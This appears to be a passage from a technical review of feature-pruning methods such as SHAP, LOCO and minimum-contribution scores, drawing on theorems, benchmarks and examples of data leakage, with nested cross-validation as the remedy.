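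The resulting ranking is backwards. On the real rows the prediction equals −x1, so x1 fully determines it, yet x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 0.5. If these predictions were correct, someone who deleted x1 and retrained on x2 alone would lose all the model's accuracy, because the average outcome is 0 for every value of x2.

These examples prove that a zero score can be wrong, but they don't show how often. Nothing in ordinary training steers a model's outputs on inputs outside the data toward values that hide a feature. In a linear model, a feature that varies has a SHAP value of zero on every row only if its coefficient is zero.

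People can hide a feature's influence on purpose, though. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's artificial inputs, so the explanations looked fair. Partial cancellation by accident is harder to rule out. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with two features and their product as a third. Filling in the product independently of the other two almost always creates an impossible row.

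### What SHAP values on scrambled data guarantee

As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose looking at the artificial rows as well. The *extended distribution* comes from drawing each feature independently from its own marginal distribution. Its *support* is the set of all combinations these draws can produce, which is all nine cells in the grid.

Their first theorem shows that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the function does not depend on that feature anywhere on that support. The real rows are part of the extended support, so deleting such a feature changes no real prediction. In the grid, x1 does not meet this condition because its SHAP value is 2 or −2 in the corners.

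The proof splits the SHAP value of feature *i* into two averages of the value function:

$$\phi_i=A_if-B_if,$$

where $A_if$ covers the coalitions that include *i* and $B_if$ covers those that don't. $B_if$ can't depend on feature *i*. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, $A_if$ equals $B_if$, so it can't depend on the feature either. It remains to show that averaging could not have erased a dependence that *f* has. $A_i$ gives the full coalition, which returns *f* itself, a weight of 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the theory of Lie algebras to prove that the other terms can't cancel it.

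Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so the second theorem covers small ones. It applies to models whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and both the rows and the background data must come from the extended distribution, written μ\*. If the mean absolute SHAP value of feature *i* is then at most ε, some function *g* that does not use the feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu^*}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]<d^2\varepsilon.$$

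This bound is weak unless ε is tiny. A constant prediction of 0.5 uses no features at all, and its squared distance from any output between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. The theorem is therefore informative only if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1}{4d^2}.$$

The score must be below 0.01 with 5 features, 0.000625 with 20, and 0.000025 with 100. Even a score this low only ensures that the pruned model does better than predicting a constant. With 20 features, limiting the typical change in a prediction to 0.1, or a squared error of 0.01, would require a score of 0.000025.

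The proof contains a tighter bound than the theorem. It first bounds the error by *d*² times the mean *squared* SHAP value, then replaces the squares with absolute values, which are at least as large because SHAP values here lie between −1 and 1. If a feature's SHAP value is 0.01 or −0.01 on every row of a 20-feature model, the published bound is 4, which is too large to be useful, while the bound with squares is 0.04.

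The factor *d*² is also a worst case. It applies when a feature acts only through an interaction among all *d* features, because SHAP then gives each of them 1/*d* of the effect. In a model built from trees with at most three splits on any path, no interaction involves more than three features. The bound for the model's raw output is then nine times the mean squared SHAP value, however many features there are. In the example with values of 0.01, the bound is 0.0009.

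The third theorem covers KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of coalitions. Nobody has proved how closely its output matches the true SHAP values, but the theorem doesn't require such a proof. It bounds the error by *d*²(ε + η), where η is the gap between the computed score and the score KernelSHAP would give with unlimited data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite evidence that this gap is small, but with 20 features the formula multiplies it by 400. A gap of 0.001 would add 0.4 to the bound, which is more than the constant's maximum error.

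The algorithm itself is easy to apply:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table separately, so that every row becomes a random mixture of values from different cases.
2. Run KernelSHAP on the scrambled table, using the same scrambled table as background data.
3. Average the absolute SHAP values of the feature.

In the grid, scrambling raises the score of x1 from 0 to 0.5, which prevents the mistake. But it leaves the score of x2 at 0.5, even though x2 could be removed without any loss after retraining. A low score on scrambled data is therefore evidence that a feature can be removed, but a high score is not evidence that the model needs the feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aimed to make a common practice sound, and they say that better methods exist for eliminating features.

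Even a small bound allows large errors on real data, because it applies to an average over the extended distribution. If ten yes/no features always agree and are "yes" half the time, scrambling produces 1,024 equally likely combinations, only two of which occur in real data. An error of 1 on every real row would add only about 0.002 to the average. An average over real data can also hide large errors when a feature matters only for a small group of cases.

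The theorems also compare *g* with the old model, not with the true outcome, and they apply to only one feature at a time. If training could find *g* or something better, the retrained model would lose little accuracy, but the theorems don't establish that training will find it.

### Deleting several copies at once

Suppose a heating model has readings from ten thermometers that always agree, plus boiler age, which is independent of them. The model is a ridge regression, whose penalty spreads the weight evenly over identical columns. Temperature's total importance, measured by mean absolute SHAP, is 1.0, so each thermometer scores 0.1. Boiler age scores 0.15. Removing every feature that scores below 0.12 would delete all ten thermometers and keep boiler age.

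With normally distributed features, as in the earlier heating example, the temperature signal accounts for 1.57 units of squared error and boiler age for only 0.04. The cut removes a signal about 44 times as valuable as the one it keeps. Each of the ten scores correctly describes how much the model uses that column, but it is a mistake to read them as a measure of how much the model uses all ten together.

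Column scrambling doesn't help, because in a linear model each thermometer still scores 0.1. On scrambled rows the ten readings vary independently and mostly cancel, so replacing them all with their averages causes a squared error of only 0.157. On real rows the readings rise and fall together, and the same replacement causes ten times as much error.

LOCO fails with just two identical thermometers, because each scores exactly zero while the other remains in the model. Deleting every feature that scores below 0.01 keeps boiler age, which scores 0.04, but removes both thermometers and raises the error by 1.57. Recalculating the scores after each deletion prevents this, because the second thermometer's score rises from 0 to 1.57 once the first is removed.

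The scores change as follows when the practitioner starts with ten thermometers and retrains after deleting each copy. Boiler age keeps its SHAP score of 0.15 and its LOCO score of 0.04 throughout.

| Thermometers left | SHAP score of each | LOCO score of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.57 |

Under SHAP with a threshold of 0.12, the practitioner deletes two thermometers and stops, because the remaining eight have risen above the threshold. The model keeps the signal but also most of the duplicates. If the practitioner keeps deleting the lowest-ranked feature until two are left, four thermometers go first, and boiler age then ranks lowest and is deleted too. The final model has two identical thermometers and no boiler age. Under LOCO, the practitioner deletes nine thermometers and ends with one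 thermometer and boiler age, with no loss of accuracy.

Recalculating either score therefore protects a shared signal, but only LOCO also identifies the spare copies. The difference will usually be less clear with real data, because columns are seldom exact copies and LOCO scores near zero are hard to estimate.

Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest another way to handle correlated features, computing LOCO for a group. They start with one feature, add the one most correlated with it, refit without both, and continue, plotting the score as the group grows. For the ten thermometers, the curve would stay at zero until the group included all ten, then jump to 1.57. A practitioner who already has a list of features to delete can compute the group score for that list with one extra round of training.

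### Should a selection score average over coalitions?

The thermometers score low because the Shapley formula divides credit among them. Several researchers argue that this is a general problem, since the formula is designed to share credit, while pruning requires deciding which features are redundant. The argument is clearest for Shapley values of predictive accuracy, where the value of a coalition of features is how much a model trained on only those features can reduce error.

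*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome, with independent noise of variance 1 added at each step. Once X3 is known, X1 and X2 don't improve the prediction. But the three features can be added to the model in six orders, and X1 removes 1 unit of error in the two orders where it is added first. It removes none in the other four, so its Shapley value is 2/6.

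The harm to pruning appears after adding a fourth feature, X4, which is independent of the chain and removes 0.25 units of error.

| Feature | Shapley value | Smallest contribution | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 | 1.83 | 1 | 1 |
| X4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Keeping the top three features by Shapley value means deleting X4, which raises the error by 0.25, whereas deleting both X1 and X2 would not raise it.

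Interventional SHAP would avoid this mistake. A model that has learned the true relationship doesn't use X1 or X2, so their interventional SHAP values are zero. But interventional SHAP can also give zero to a feature that the model needs, as in the grid, whereas Shapley scores that account for correlations tend to err the other way, by giving credit to features that the model doesn't need.

A low Shapley value of predictive accuracy still offers some assurance about deleting that feature alone. With ideal models, adding a feature never makes predictions worse, so no contribution is negative. The coalition of all the other features has a weight of 1/*d*, so the feature's LOCO score can't exceed *d* times its Shapley value. With 20 features, if one has a Shapley value of 0.001, the loss from deleting it is at most 0.02.

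### The axioms behind the Shapley value

Much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from a uniqueness theorem. It is the only way of dividing credit that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the value of the full set of features.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- *Dummy*: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.
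- *Linearity*: if the value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

Pruning often requires breaking these rules, although they are sensible for sharing winnings. When two columns are identical, pruning should remove only one of them, but symmetry gives both the same score. Efficiency then makes the copies share a fixed total. The dummy axiom guarantees a feature a score of zero only under a very strict condition, which X1 and X2 in the chain don't meet even though both are redundant.

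Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use simple invented counterexamples in *Shapley values for feature selection* to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against the goals of feature selection. Zheng and Raskutti likewise state that ranking features by Shapley value cannot in general recover the smallest set that predicts as well as the full set.

Verdinelli and Wasserman question whether the Shapley axioms suit statistical models. Most coalitions correspond to poor models that nobody would use, so they see no reason for those coalitions to influence the score. They also doubt that importance should add up when features interact. A Shapley value of 7.2 has no clear meaning, whereas a LOCO score of 7.2 is the increase in error from removing the feature. They conclude that Shapley values take far more computation and offer little that LOCO does not.

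Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant column can change every feature's score. Suppose features A and B have values of 2 and 4 alone and 12 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 7, so B ranks first. If someone adds an exact copy of B, the paper's formulas give A a Shapley value of 6 and B and its copy 3 each. A now ranks first, even though the data contain no new information and the predictions are unchanged. This calculation uses the observational version of SHAP for a single prediction, but the order of a global ranking can change in the same way, so the choice of columns partly determines the ranking.

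Sharing credit can protect correlated features, which is the usual reply, but the protection weakens as the number of copies grows. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote Williamson and Feng, who point out that two collinear features can both get zero from other measures, while the Shapley value gives both the same positive score. Each of two copies gets half the credit, but each of ten gets only a tenth, which was too little to keep the thermometers in the model.

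Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, raise an objection that matters less for pruning. The rule "x1 and (x2 or x3)" gives "false" whenever x1 is false, so x2 and x3 are then irrelevant to the prediction. Yet when x1 and x2 are false and x3 is true, x3 has a Shapley value of 0.083 and x2 has one of −0.042. They also prove that, for other functions, a feature irrelevant in this sense can get a larger value than a relevant one. But x3 does matter when x1 is true and x2 is false, so giving it a positive global score is not a mistake.

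### Taking the minimum instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti propose scoring each feature by its smallest contribution instead of its average contribution. A feature scores zero if it adds nothing to at least one coalition of other features. In the chain example, this score correctly keeps X3 and X4 and discards X1 and X2.

The method assumes *null monotonicity*, which means that a feature that adds nothing to one set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. The earlier two-coin example violates this assumption. Neither coin is informative alone, so the minimum rule would discard both, although together they determine the outcome.

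Measurement error is a more ordinary way the assumption can break. Suppose a sensor reading is the true temperature plus an error of equal variance, the outcome is the true temperature, and another column records the error. On its own, the error column doesn't help predict the outcome, so its minimum contribution is zero. But subtracting the error from the reading gives the true temperature, so a model with both columns can explain all of the outcome's variance, while a model with only the reading can explain half. The Shapley value, which averages the column's contributions, would be a quarter of the variance, so it is a better guide here than the minimum.

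Zheng and Raskutti's assumptions exclude both cases. They assume that no two influences cancel by coincidence and that the outcome does not affect any feature. Their causal diagram contains only the measured features and the outcome, which rules out the sensor example, where the true temperature is an unmeasured cause. A practitioner usually can't tell from the table alone whether it contains such a pair of columns.

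### When a score of zero is enough

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) replaces the Shapley axioms with the single requirement that a feature's importance be zero if and only if the feature carries no information about the outcome once all the others are known. LOCO meets this requirement under standard assumptions about the noise, but Shapley values of predictive accuracy don't. If two features correlate at 0.6 and only the first affects the outcome, the second still gets 18 per cent of the credit, because it removes 36 per cent of the explainable error when it is added first and none when it is added second, and the Shapley value averages the two.

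Verdinelli and Wasserman start from a different idea of importance. One of their axioms is that a feature's score should not change merely because the feature correlates with others. They call such a change *correlation distortion*. Their *decorrelated LOCO* estimates what the score would be if the feature were independent of the rest. This requires predictions for combinations of feature values with little or no data, which made the score of an important feature much too small in one of their simulations. They call the correction "a Faustian bargain" and recommend the simpler adjusted LOCO.

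Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether correlation distorts a score depends on what the score is for. The number of rooms and the floor area give overlapping information about a house's price, so someone interested in each feature's unique contribution would want both to score lower. The same applies to pruning, because the overlap makes one of the two removable. The correlation-free score is better suited to measuring how strongly the outcome depends on a feature.

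Their requirement also means that all features with a true score of zero can be removed at once if no feature is an exact function of the others and the data have no gaps that create such a dependence in part of their range. The remaining features form the *Markov boundary*, the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative. Repeated features, such as identical thermometers, violate this condition, so Reyero Lobo and colleagues advise filtering them out first or choosing one feature to represent each group.

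This result doesn't extend to scores that are small but not zero. In the first heating example, neither floor area nor the number of rooms was an exact function of the other, yet deleting both raised the error by about ten times the sum of their LOCO scores. A removal threshold just above zero can therefore allow the problem that the condition rules out.

It is also hard to establish from data that a feature's true score is zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman explain that the usual confidence intervals for LOCO become unreliable as the true score approaches zero, and features with scores near zero are the ones considered for pruning. To correct for this, they widen the interval on each side by the outcome's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of rows. With 1,000 rows and a standard deviation of 1, that adds about 0.03 to each side, which is nearly as large as boiler age's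 score in the thermometer example.

The model can also bias the estimate. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated an outcome that depended strongly on one feature, with a coefficient of 5, and on 20 others. The adjusted LOCO score should have been the same at every level of correlation, but standard random forests underestimated it, and the error grew as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first, then a forest to its residuals, largely fixed the problem. A feature may therefore score low because the forest fits poorly, even when the feature isn't redundant.

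Finally, a score of zero applies only to the loss used to compute it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues repeat an example from Ewald and colleagues in which one feature sets the average outcome and another sets only the spread of outcomes. Under squared error, the second feature has a LOCO score of zero, and deleting it does not affect the predicted averages. But that feature is needed if the model must also report how uncertain its predictions are.

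## What happens to accuracy when low-ranked features are removed?

The most direct way to check a deletion is to retrain the model without the features and measure its error on held-out data. Comparing that error with the error of a model trained on all the features shows how much the deletion affected accuracy. A further comparison, with a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen features, shows whether the ranking works better than random selection. Many studies include only one of these comparisons.

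### Fifteen selection methods on 71 datasets

In *SelectArena*, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) compared 15 selection methods, including random selection, on 71 real tables. For tables with up to 100 features, they kept from one sixth to five sixths of the columns, in steps of one sixth. They kept smaller shares of larger tables, so a table with 10,000 features would keep between 5 and 2,155. They then trained five kinds of model on each selection: a linear model, a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network and TabICLv2, a model pretrained on many other tables. With three random seeds, this came to 79,875 runs.

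They scored each method by how much it reduced the error compared with random selection:

$$I=100\times\frac{\text{Err}_{\text{random}}-\text{Err}_{\text{method}}}{\text{Err}_{\text{random}}}.$$

If the error is one minus the AUC, a score of 26 per cent would mean an improvement from an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.85. The table gives results for ten of the methods. Its stability column shows the selection stability score over 25 bootstrap samples. For the noise test, Schäfer and colleagues added one column of random numbers for every two features in the dataset and recorded the share of selected columns that were original features.

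| Method | Error reduction | Stability | Original columns in noise test | Runs over time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-forest impurity | 26.2% | 0.54 | 77% | 0% |
| Mutual information | 23.8% | 0.65 | 88% | 0% |
| Single decision tree | 23.8% | 0.43 | 71% | 0% |
| F-test | 22.8% | 0.68 | 92% | 0% |
| Lasso | 20.9% | 0.37 | 84% | 4% |
| Forward selection | 18.2% | 0.28 | 78% | 45% |
| LOCO | 13.0% | 0.17 | 73% | 23% |
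| Backward elimination | 11.4% | 0.24 | 73% | 47% |
| Random selection | 0% | 0.00 | 68% | 0% |
| Laplacian score | −18.6% | 0.66 | 88% | 0% |

Impurity importance from a random forest ranked first for accuracy. The F-test, which scores each feature separately by how far apart its averages are across the outcome groups, was nearly as accurate, and a significance test on the methods' ranks found no reliable difference between the two. The F-test was also more stable, better at rejecting noise and more than 50 times faster. In Oh's benchmark, which varied the data less, the two methods had been about equally stable.

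Choosing a feature-selection method for its stability can lead to poor predictions. The Laplacian score's selections were among the most stable in the benchmark, but they predicted worse than random selections. The score ignores the outcome and favours features whose values are similar among neighbouring cases.

Forward selection and backward elimination retrain a model for every candidate feature, and almost half their runs reached the one-hour limit. Schäfer and colleagues then filled or trimmed most of the unfinished selections at random, so the methods' low scores partly reflect how slowly they run. The time limit explains less of LOCO's poor result, because only 7.5 per cent of its runs ended with random choices. A more likely cause is that each LOCO score measures the effect of removing one feature, while Schäfer and colleagues used the scores to remove many at once. They did not test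 that explanation or include SHAP or permutation importance in the benchmark.

The benchmark compares each method only with random selection. The results tables have a column for each of the 15 methods but none for a model that keeps every feature, so they show which ranking was best at a given budget but not how much accuracy was lost to pruning. Schäfer and colleagues also reran the benchmark on one seed without the random trimming, so that an interrupted backward elimination kept every feature it had not yet deleted. Backward elimination's error reduction rose from 10 to 28 per cent, and it moved from twelfth place to first in the overall ranking. They rightly call this a breach of the budget, not a real gain, but it suggests that on the slowest datasets, having more features helped more than having well-chosen ones.

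### Comparisons with the full set of features

Removing even a modest share of the features can reduce accuracy considerably. Zhao, Liu and Parilina (2025), in *Strategic Inputs*, deleted the lowest-ranked 20 per cent of features from each of ten public datasets and retrained four kinds of neural network, with three seeds each. They ranked the features in two ways, by permutation importance and by ShapG, which approximates Shapley values by considering mainly small groups of related features. They applied ShapG to the correctness of each prediction rather than its size.

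On the five classification datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 per cent with ShapG and 3.7 per cent with permutation importance. Zhao and colleagues describe this as strong robustness, but the networks made about a fifth more mistakes. Averaged over the four networks, the share of wrong predictions rose from 15.1 per cent to 17.9 per cent with ShapG and 18.2 per cent with permutation importance. Pruning lowered accuracy by more than twice the 1.3 percentage points that separated the best network from the worst when all features were kept.

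On the five regression datasets, the share of the outcome's variance that the models explained fell by 9.0 per cent when features were removed by ShapG ranking, but only 1.4 per cent when they were removed by permutation importance. Some of these datasets had only eight or nine features, so there may have been few that could be removed without reducing accuracy. The study also did not test removing a random fifth of the features, so it is unclear whether that would have done more harm.

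Training time fell on average, but some networks took longer to train with fewer features because training continued until the validation score stopped improving, which sometimes took more rounds.

Much deeper cuts left accuracy almost unchanged in two of the three datasets in Plechta's *Feature Reduction in Random Forests with SHAP-Based Importance Scores*. Plechta trained random forests of 20 trees, removed the features with the lowest SHAP scores in stages, and retrained after each stage. These SHAP scores measured changes in accuracy, not in predictions. The number of features is in brackets.

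| Dataset | All features | Partly pruned | Two features | One feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine failure | 91.0% (9) | 91.0% (5) | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| Manufacturing defects | 95.8% (16) | 95.7% (4) | 83.0% | 82.4% |
| Company bankruptcy | 96.7% (95) | 97.0% (6) | 96.3% | 96.5% |

In the manufacturing data, accuracy barely changed as Plechta cut the number of features from 16 to four, then fell to 92.9 per cent with three and 83.0 per cent with two. Even if earlier deletions have had little effect, a practitioner can't assume that the next one will be harmless.

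The bankruptcy result is less impressive than it looks because only about 3 per cent of the companies in that dataset went bankrupt. A model that always predicts survival would be right about 97 per cent of the time, so the forest could have lost most of its ability to detect bankruptcies without any visible change in accuracy. AUC or a count of missed bankruptcies would have been a better test. Plechta also used a single split of the data and a fixed seed, so differences of a percentage point may be due to chance.

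Plechta found that the top-ranked features mostly kept their ranks as other features were removed, while low-ranked features often changed rank. A ranking computed once, before any removal, is therefore least reliable for the low-ranked features, which are pruned first.

### Two studies of card fraud

Kraev, Koseoglu and colleagues (2024), in *shap-select*, tried to improve on ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value. They train a model, compute its SHAP values on separate validation rows, and regress the true outcome on those values. If a feature's SHAP values move predictions towards the truth, its coefficient should be positive. A negative coefficient means the model would do better on average if it ignored that feature's contribution. The method repeatedly drops the weakest feature and refits the regression, then keeps the features whose coefficients are positive and statistically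 significant. Unlike ranking by mean absolute SHAP, this method uses the true outcome. The model doesn't need to be retrained until the end.

The experiment used 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The F1 score in the table combines the share of frauds the model caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. The last column is calculated from the accuracies in the paper and the size of the test set, about 57,000 transactions.

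| Selection method | Features kept | F1 score | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.859 | 25 |
| Recursive elimination | 15 | 0.857 | 25 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 15 | 0.869 | 23 |
| shap-select | 6 | 0.870 | 23 |
| Boruta | 11 | 0.881 | 21 |

Boruta, an older method, compares each feature's importance with that of shuffled copies. It had the highest score, although Kraev and colleagues write at one point that shap-select performed best. The comparison depends on a difference of four transactions, from one split and one seed. This is reasonable evidence that six features did about as well as 30 on these data, but it doesn't show that pruning improved the model or which method was best.

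Kraev and colleagues also retrained the model on the selected features and applied shap-select again. Whenever this second round removed more features, performance fell. They give no figures or explanation, but the significance rule may partly explain the drop. The validation set contained only about 100 frauds, so a feature with a small real effect could easily miss the 5 per cent threshold. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a feature is useless, and each extra round risks removing more useful features.

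*Feature selection strategies* lists the top 15 features for card fraud from Extra Trees, a forest-like model, ranked by SHAP and by the model's built-in importance. The two lists share 13 features, and their top tens contain the same features in a different order. Someone who kept ten features would train the same model with either ranking. If they kept 15, two of the features would depend on which ranking was used.

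The features in card-fraud data of this kind are easy to rank because most of them are principal components, which are combinations of the original measurements constructed to be uncorrelated. The data therefore contain few near-copies, which are the main reason that importance methods disagree and that deleting groups of features goes wrong.

### Deleting the most important features first

Researchers who work on images have run a similar experiment from the other end of the ranking. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether methods that rank an image's pixels by importance pick out the pixels that matter. Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", has three steps:

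1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share, from 10 to 90 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks on the altered images and measure their accuracy.

The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall. They trained five networks for each setting and used three large collections of photographs.

The retraining was essential. On the ImageNet collection, the original network classified 76.7 per cent of images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues blanked out a random 90 per cent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but networks trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar kind of image rather than the missing information. Permutation importance has the same problem, because shuffling a column also gives the model unfamiliar inputs.

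Three popular gradient-based rankings did worse than random rankings. Removing their top pixels reduced the retrained networks' accuracy less than removing random pixels did, at every level of deletion and in all three datasets. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient estimates, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better than random.

Pruning keeps the highest-ranked features, so it is closer to a variant of the test that Hooker and colleagues call "keep and retrain". They kept the highest-ranked pixels, blanked out the rest and retrained the model. In this test, the good and bad rankings gave similar accuracy. As with the breast-cancer gene lists, many different selections were good enough, so high accuracy after pruning is weak evidence that the ranking was right.

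*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to a collection of small images. Smoothing one method's map of important pixels raised its score to the level of the leading methods, so ROAR scores partly depend on how smooth the map is. With DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. The ranking may have been poor, or the remaining pixels may have repeated the information in the removed ones. Hooker and colleagues had acknowledged this ambiguity, which led Schäfer and colleagues to test their methods with added noise columns instead of ROAR.

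Another problem with blanking different pixels in each image is that the outline of the blank area can reveal what was in the picture, and a retrained network can learn from that outline. Deleting a whole column from a table avoids this problem because the column disappears for every case.

### Why a useless feature can improve a model

Accuracy can fall after a feature is deleted even if the feature carried no information about the outcome. Mentch and Zhou (2020) showed this in *Getting Better from Worse* by adding columns of random numbers to a model, which improved its accuracy.

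Mentch and Zhou added noise columns to simulated data with 100 rows and five useful features. They then used *bagging*, which is like a random forest except that every tree can choose from all the features at every split. When the useful features explained about 1 per cent as much variation in the outcome as random noise did, error kept falling as they added up to 250 columns. With about 25 added, bagging already beat the best random forest trained on the original five features. When that figure was 14 per cent, adding about 50 columns helped, but adding more did harm. Noise columns that correlated with the useful features, but carried no further information about the outcome, could help at higher signal levels too.

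The noise columns act as *regularisation*, which is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. By chance, some noise columns look as useful as a weak real feature and take some of its splits, so the averaged model relies less on each real feature. This can help when the data are too few to estimate an effect well. Suppose a feature's true coefficient is 0.2 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.3. The expected squared error is then 0.09. Halving every estimate introduces a bias of 0.1 but also halves the standard error, so the expected squared error falls to 0.01 + 0.0225, or about 0.03.

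For linear models the effect has an exact form, which Mentch and Zhou take from work by Kobak and colleagues. Let *X* be the table of real features, *y* the outcome and *N* a table of *q* noise columns, each with variance λ/*q*. With more columns than rows, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. The set with the smallest sum of squares gives the real features the coefficients

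$$\hat\beta=X^{\top}(XX^{\top}+NN^{\top})^{-1}y.$$

Each diagonal entry of $NN^{\top}$ is a sum of *q* squares that average λ/*q*, so it approaches λ as *q* grows, while the other entries approach zero. In the limit,

$$\hat\beta\to X^{\top}(XX^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

which is the solution of ridge regression with penalty λ. Adding many faint noise columns is therefore equivalent to adding a standard penalty on large coefficients.

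The benefit also appeared with real data. Mentch and Zhou took 14 datasets, added random variation to the outcomes and tuned the number of noise columns to add. In 12 of the 14, these columns soon made bagging more accurate, and the gain grew as the outcomes became noisier. The two exceptions had the most features, many of which may already have been noise.

Formal tests of importance can lead to the same mistake. Mentch and Zhou applied a published test that compares a model's error with and without a group of features. They ran it on columns of pure noise, which a test at the 5 per cent level should flag as important in 5 per cent of trials. With a weak signal and many columns, it flagged them in nearly 30 per cent. The test was working correctly, because the noise did improve the predictions. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) also argues that it is a mistake to conclude that a feature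 tells us something about the outcome because the model predicts better with it.

Replacing the suspect columns with new random ones, instead of deleting them, brought the false alarm rate back to about 5 per cent, but only when the replacements came from the same distribution as the originals. When the suspect noise was correlated with a real feature and the replacement was not, the test identified the noise as important far too often, except when the signal was very weak. Shuffled values are not a safe substitute, because shuffling a column breaks its correlations with other features.

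A model can lose accuracy after pruning even if the removed feature held no useful information. Suppose a clinic's model gets worse without a certain blood test. If replacing the test results with random numbers restores the accuracy, the clinic has no reason to keep drawing blood for it. Adjusting the model itself is usually a better remedy, for example by letting a forest consider fewer features at each split. Practitioners should tune the full and pruned models separately before comparing them, because settings that suited 50 features may let a model with ten fit the noise.

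### Ranking on all the data before cross-validation

A comparison of accuracy is valid only if the held-out rows were not used to choose the features. People often break this rule without noticing, by ranking the features on the whole table, keeping the best, and only then starting cross-validation.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A table has 20 patients, ten ill and ten healthy, and 1,000 yes/no features that are all coin tosses. No model can predict the illness of a new patient from them better than chance. But with so many features, some will match the illness column by luck. The probability that a given feature agrees with at least 17 of the 20 outcomes, or disagrees with at least 17, is

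$$2\times\frac{1140+190+20+1}{2^{20}}\approx0.0026.$$

Among 1,000 features, about 2.6 will do so on average, and more than nine out of ten such tables will contain at least one.

Suppose the researcher finds a feature that agrees with 17 outcomes, keeps only that feature and runs a five-fold cross-validation. Each training set has 16 patients, at least 13 of whom fit the rule "yes means ill", so the model learns this rule every time. Over the five folds it correctly classifies 17 of the 20 held-out patients, giving a reported accuracy of 85 per cent when the true accuracy is 50 per cent.

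Keeping more features raises the misleading accuracy further. About 12 of the 1,000 features will agree or disagree with at least 16 of the 20 outcomes. If the researcher keeps nine of them, reverses any that mostly disagree, and predicts by majority vote, each feature is right for at least 80 per cent of these patients, and the majority is right for about 98 per cent.

The cross-validation failed because the researcher had already used the held-out patients to choose the features. If the researcher repeats the ranking within each fold, using only its 16 training patients, the top-ranked feature may match the labels of 14 or 15 of them. It still predicts the other four no better than chance, so the expected accuracy is 50 per cent, as it should be.

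Ambroise and McLachlan pointed out this bias in 2002, in research that used gene activity to classify tumours. The bias is worst in such data, where features far outnumber patients. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* calls it the most severe form of information leak in the field and cites nine publications whose results contained it even after the problem was well known. The bias is much smaller when rows far outnumber features. With 10,000 rows and 30 coin-toss features, the best feature would appear to be right only about 51 per cent of the time.

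A milder leak occurs when the researcher ranks features using only training rows but chooses how many to keep by the model's score on the held-out rows, then reports that score. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* explains that this is wrong because choosing the subset is part of training. Suppose 12 models each have a true accuracy of 50 per cent and each is tested on 100 different cases. Chance alone moves each score by about 5 points, and the highest of the 12 scores will average about 58 per cent. Models tested on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Plechta's accuracy of 97.0 per cent with six features tied for the highest of 12 results on one test set, so it is probably slightly too high.

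Trying several kinds of model and reporting the best has the same effect. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* measures this bias on real gene data using ten classification methods, some with several settings and gene selections. It describes the effect of picking the best classifier as drastic.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation repairs both leaks by placing one cross-validation inside another. The inner one makes the choices and the outer one measures the result:

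1. Divide the rows into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining rows into five inner folds. For each inner fold, rank the features on the other four, train a model for every candidate number of features and score it on the fold left out.
3. Choose the number of features with the best average inner score.
4. Rank the features again on all the rows outside the outer fold, keep the chosen number and train a model.
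5. Score this model once on the outer fold.
6. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the five scores.

Every other choice that depends on the outcome, such as the model's settings or the importance method, belongs in the inner part too. In the coin-toss table, the inner scores would also be around 50 per cent, and one number of features would score highest by luck. That choice would not use the outer patients' data, so the final score would still average 50 per cent.

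The main drawback is computing time. With 12 candidate numbers of features, the inner loops train 5 × 5 × 12 = 300 models and the outer loop trains five more, not counting the models that produce the rankings. This takes minutes on small tables. For large networks, using a single test set, left untouched until the end, takes less computing time, though its score will be less precise if the set is small.

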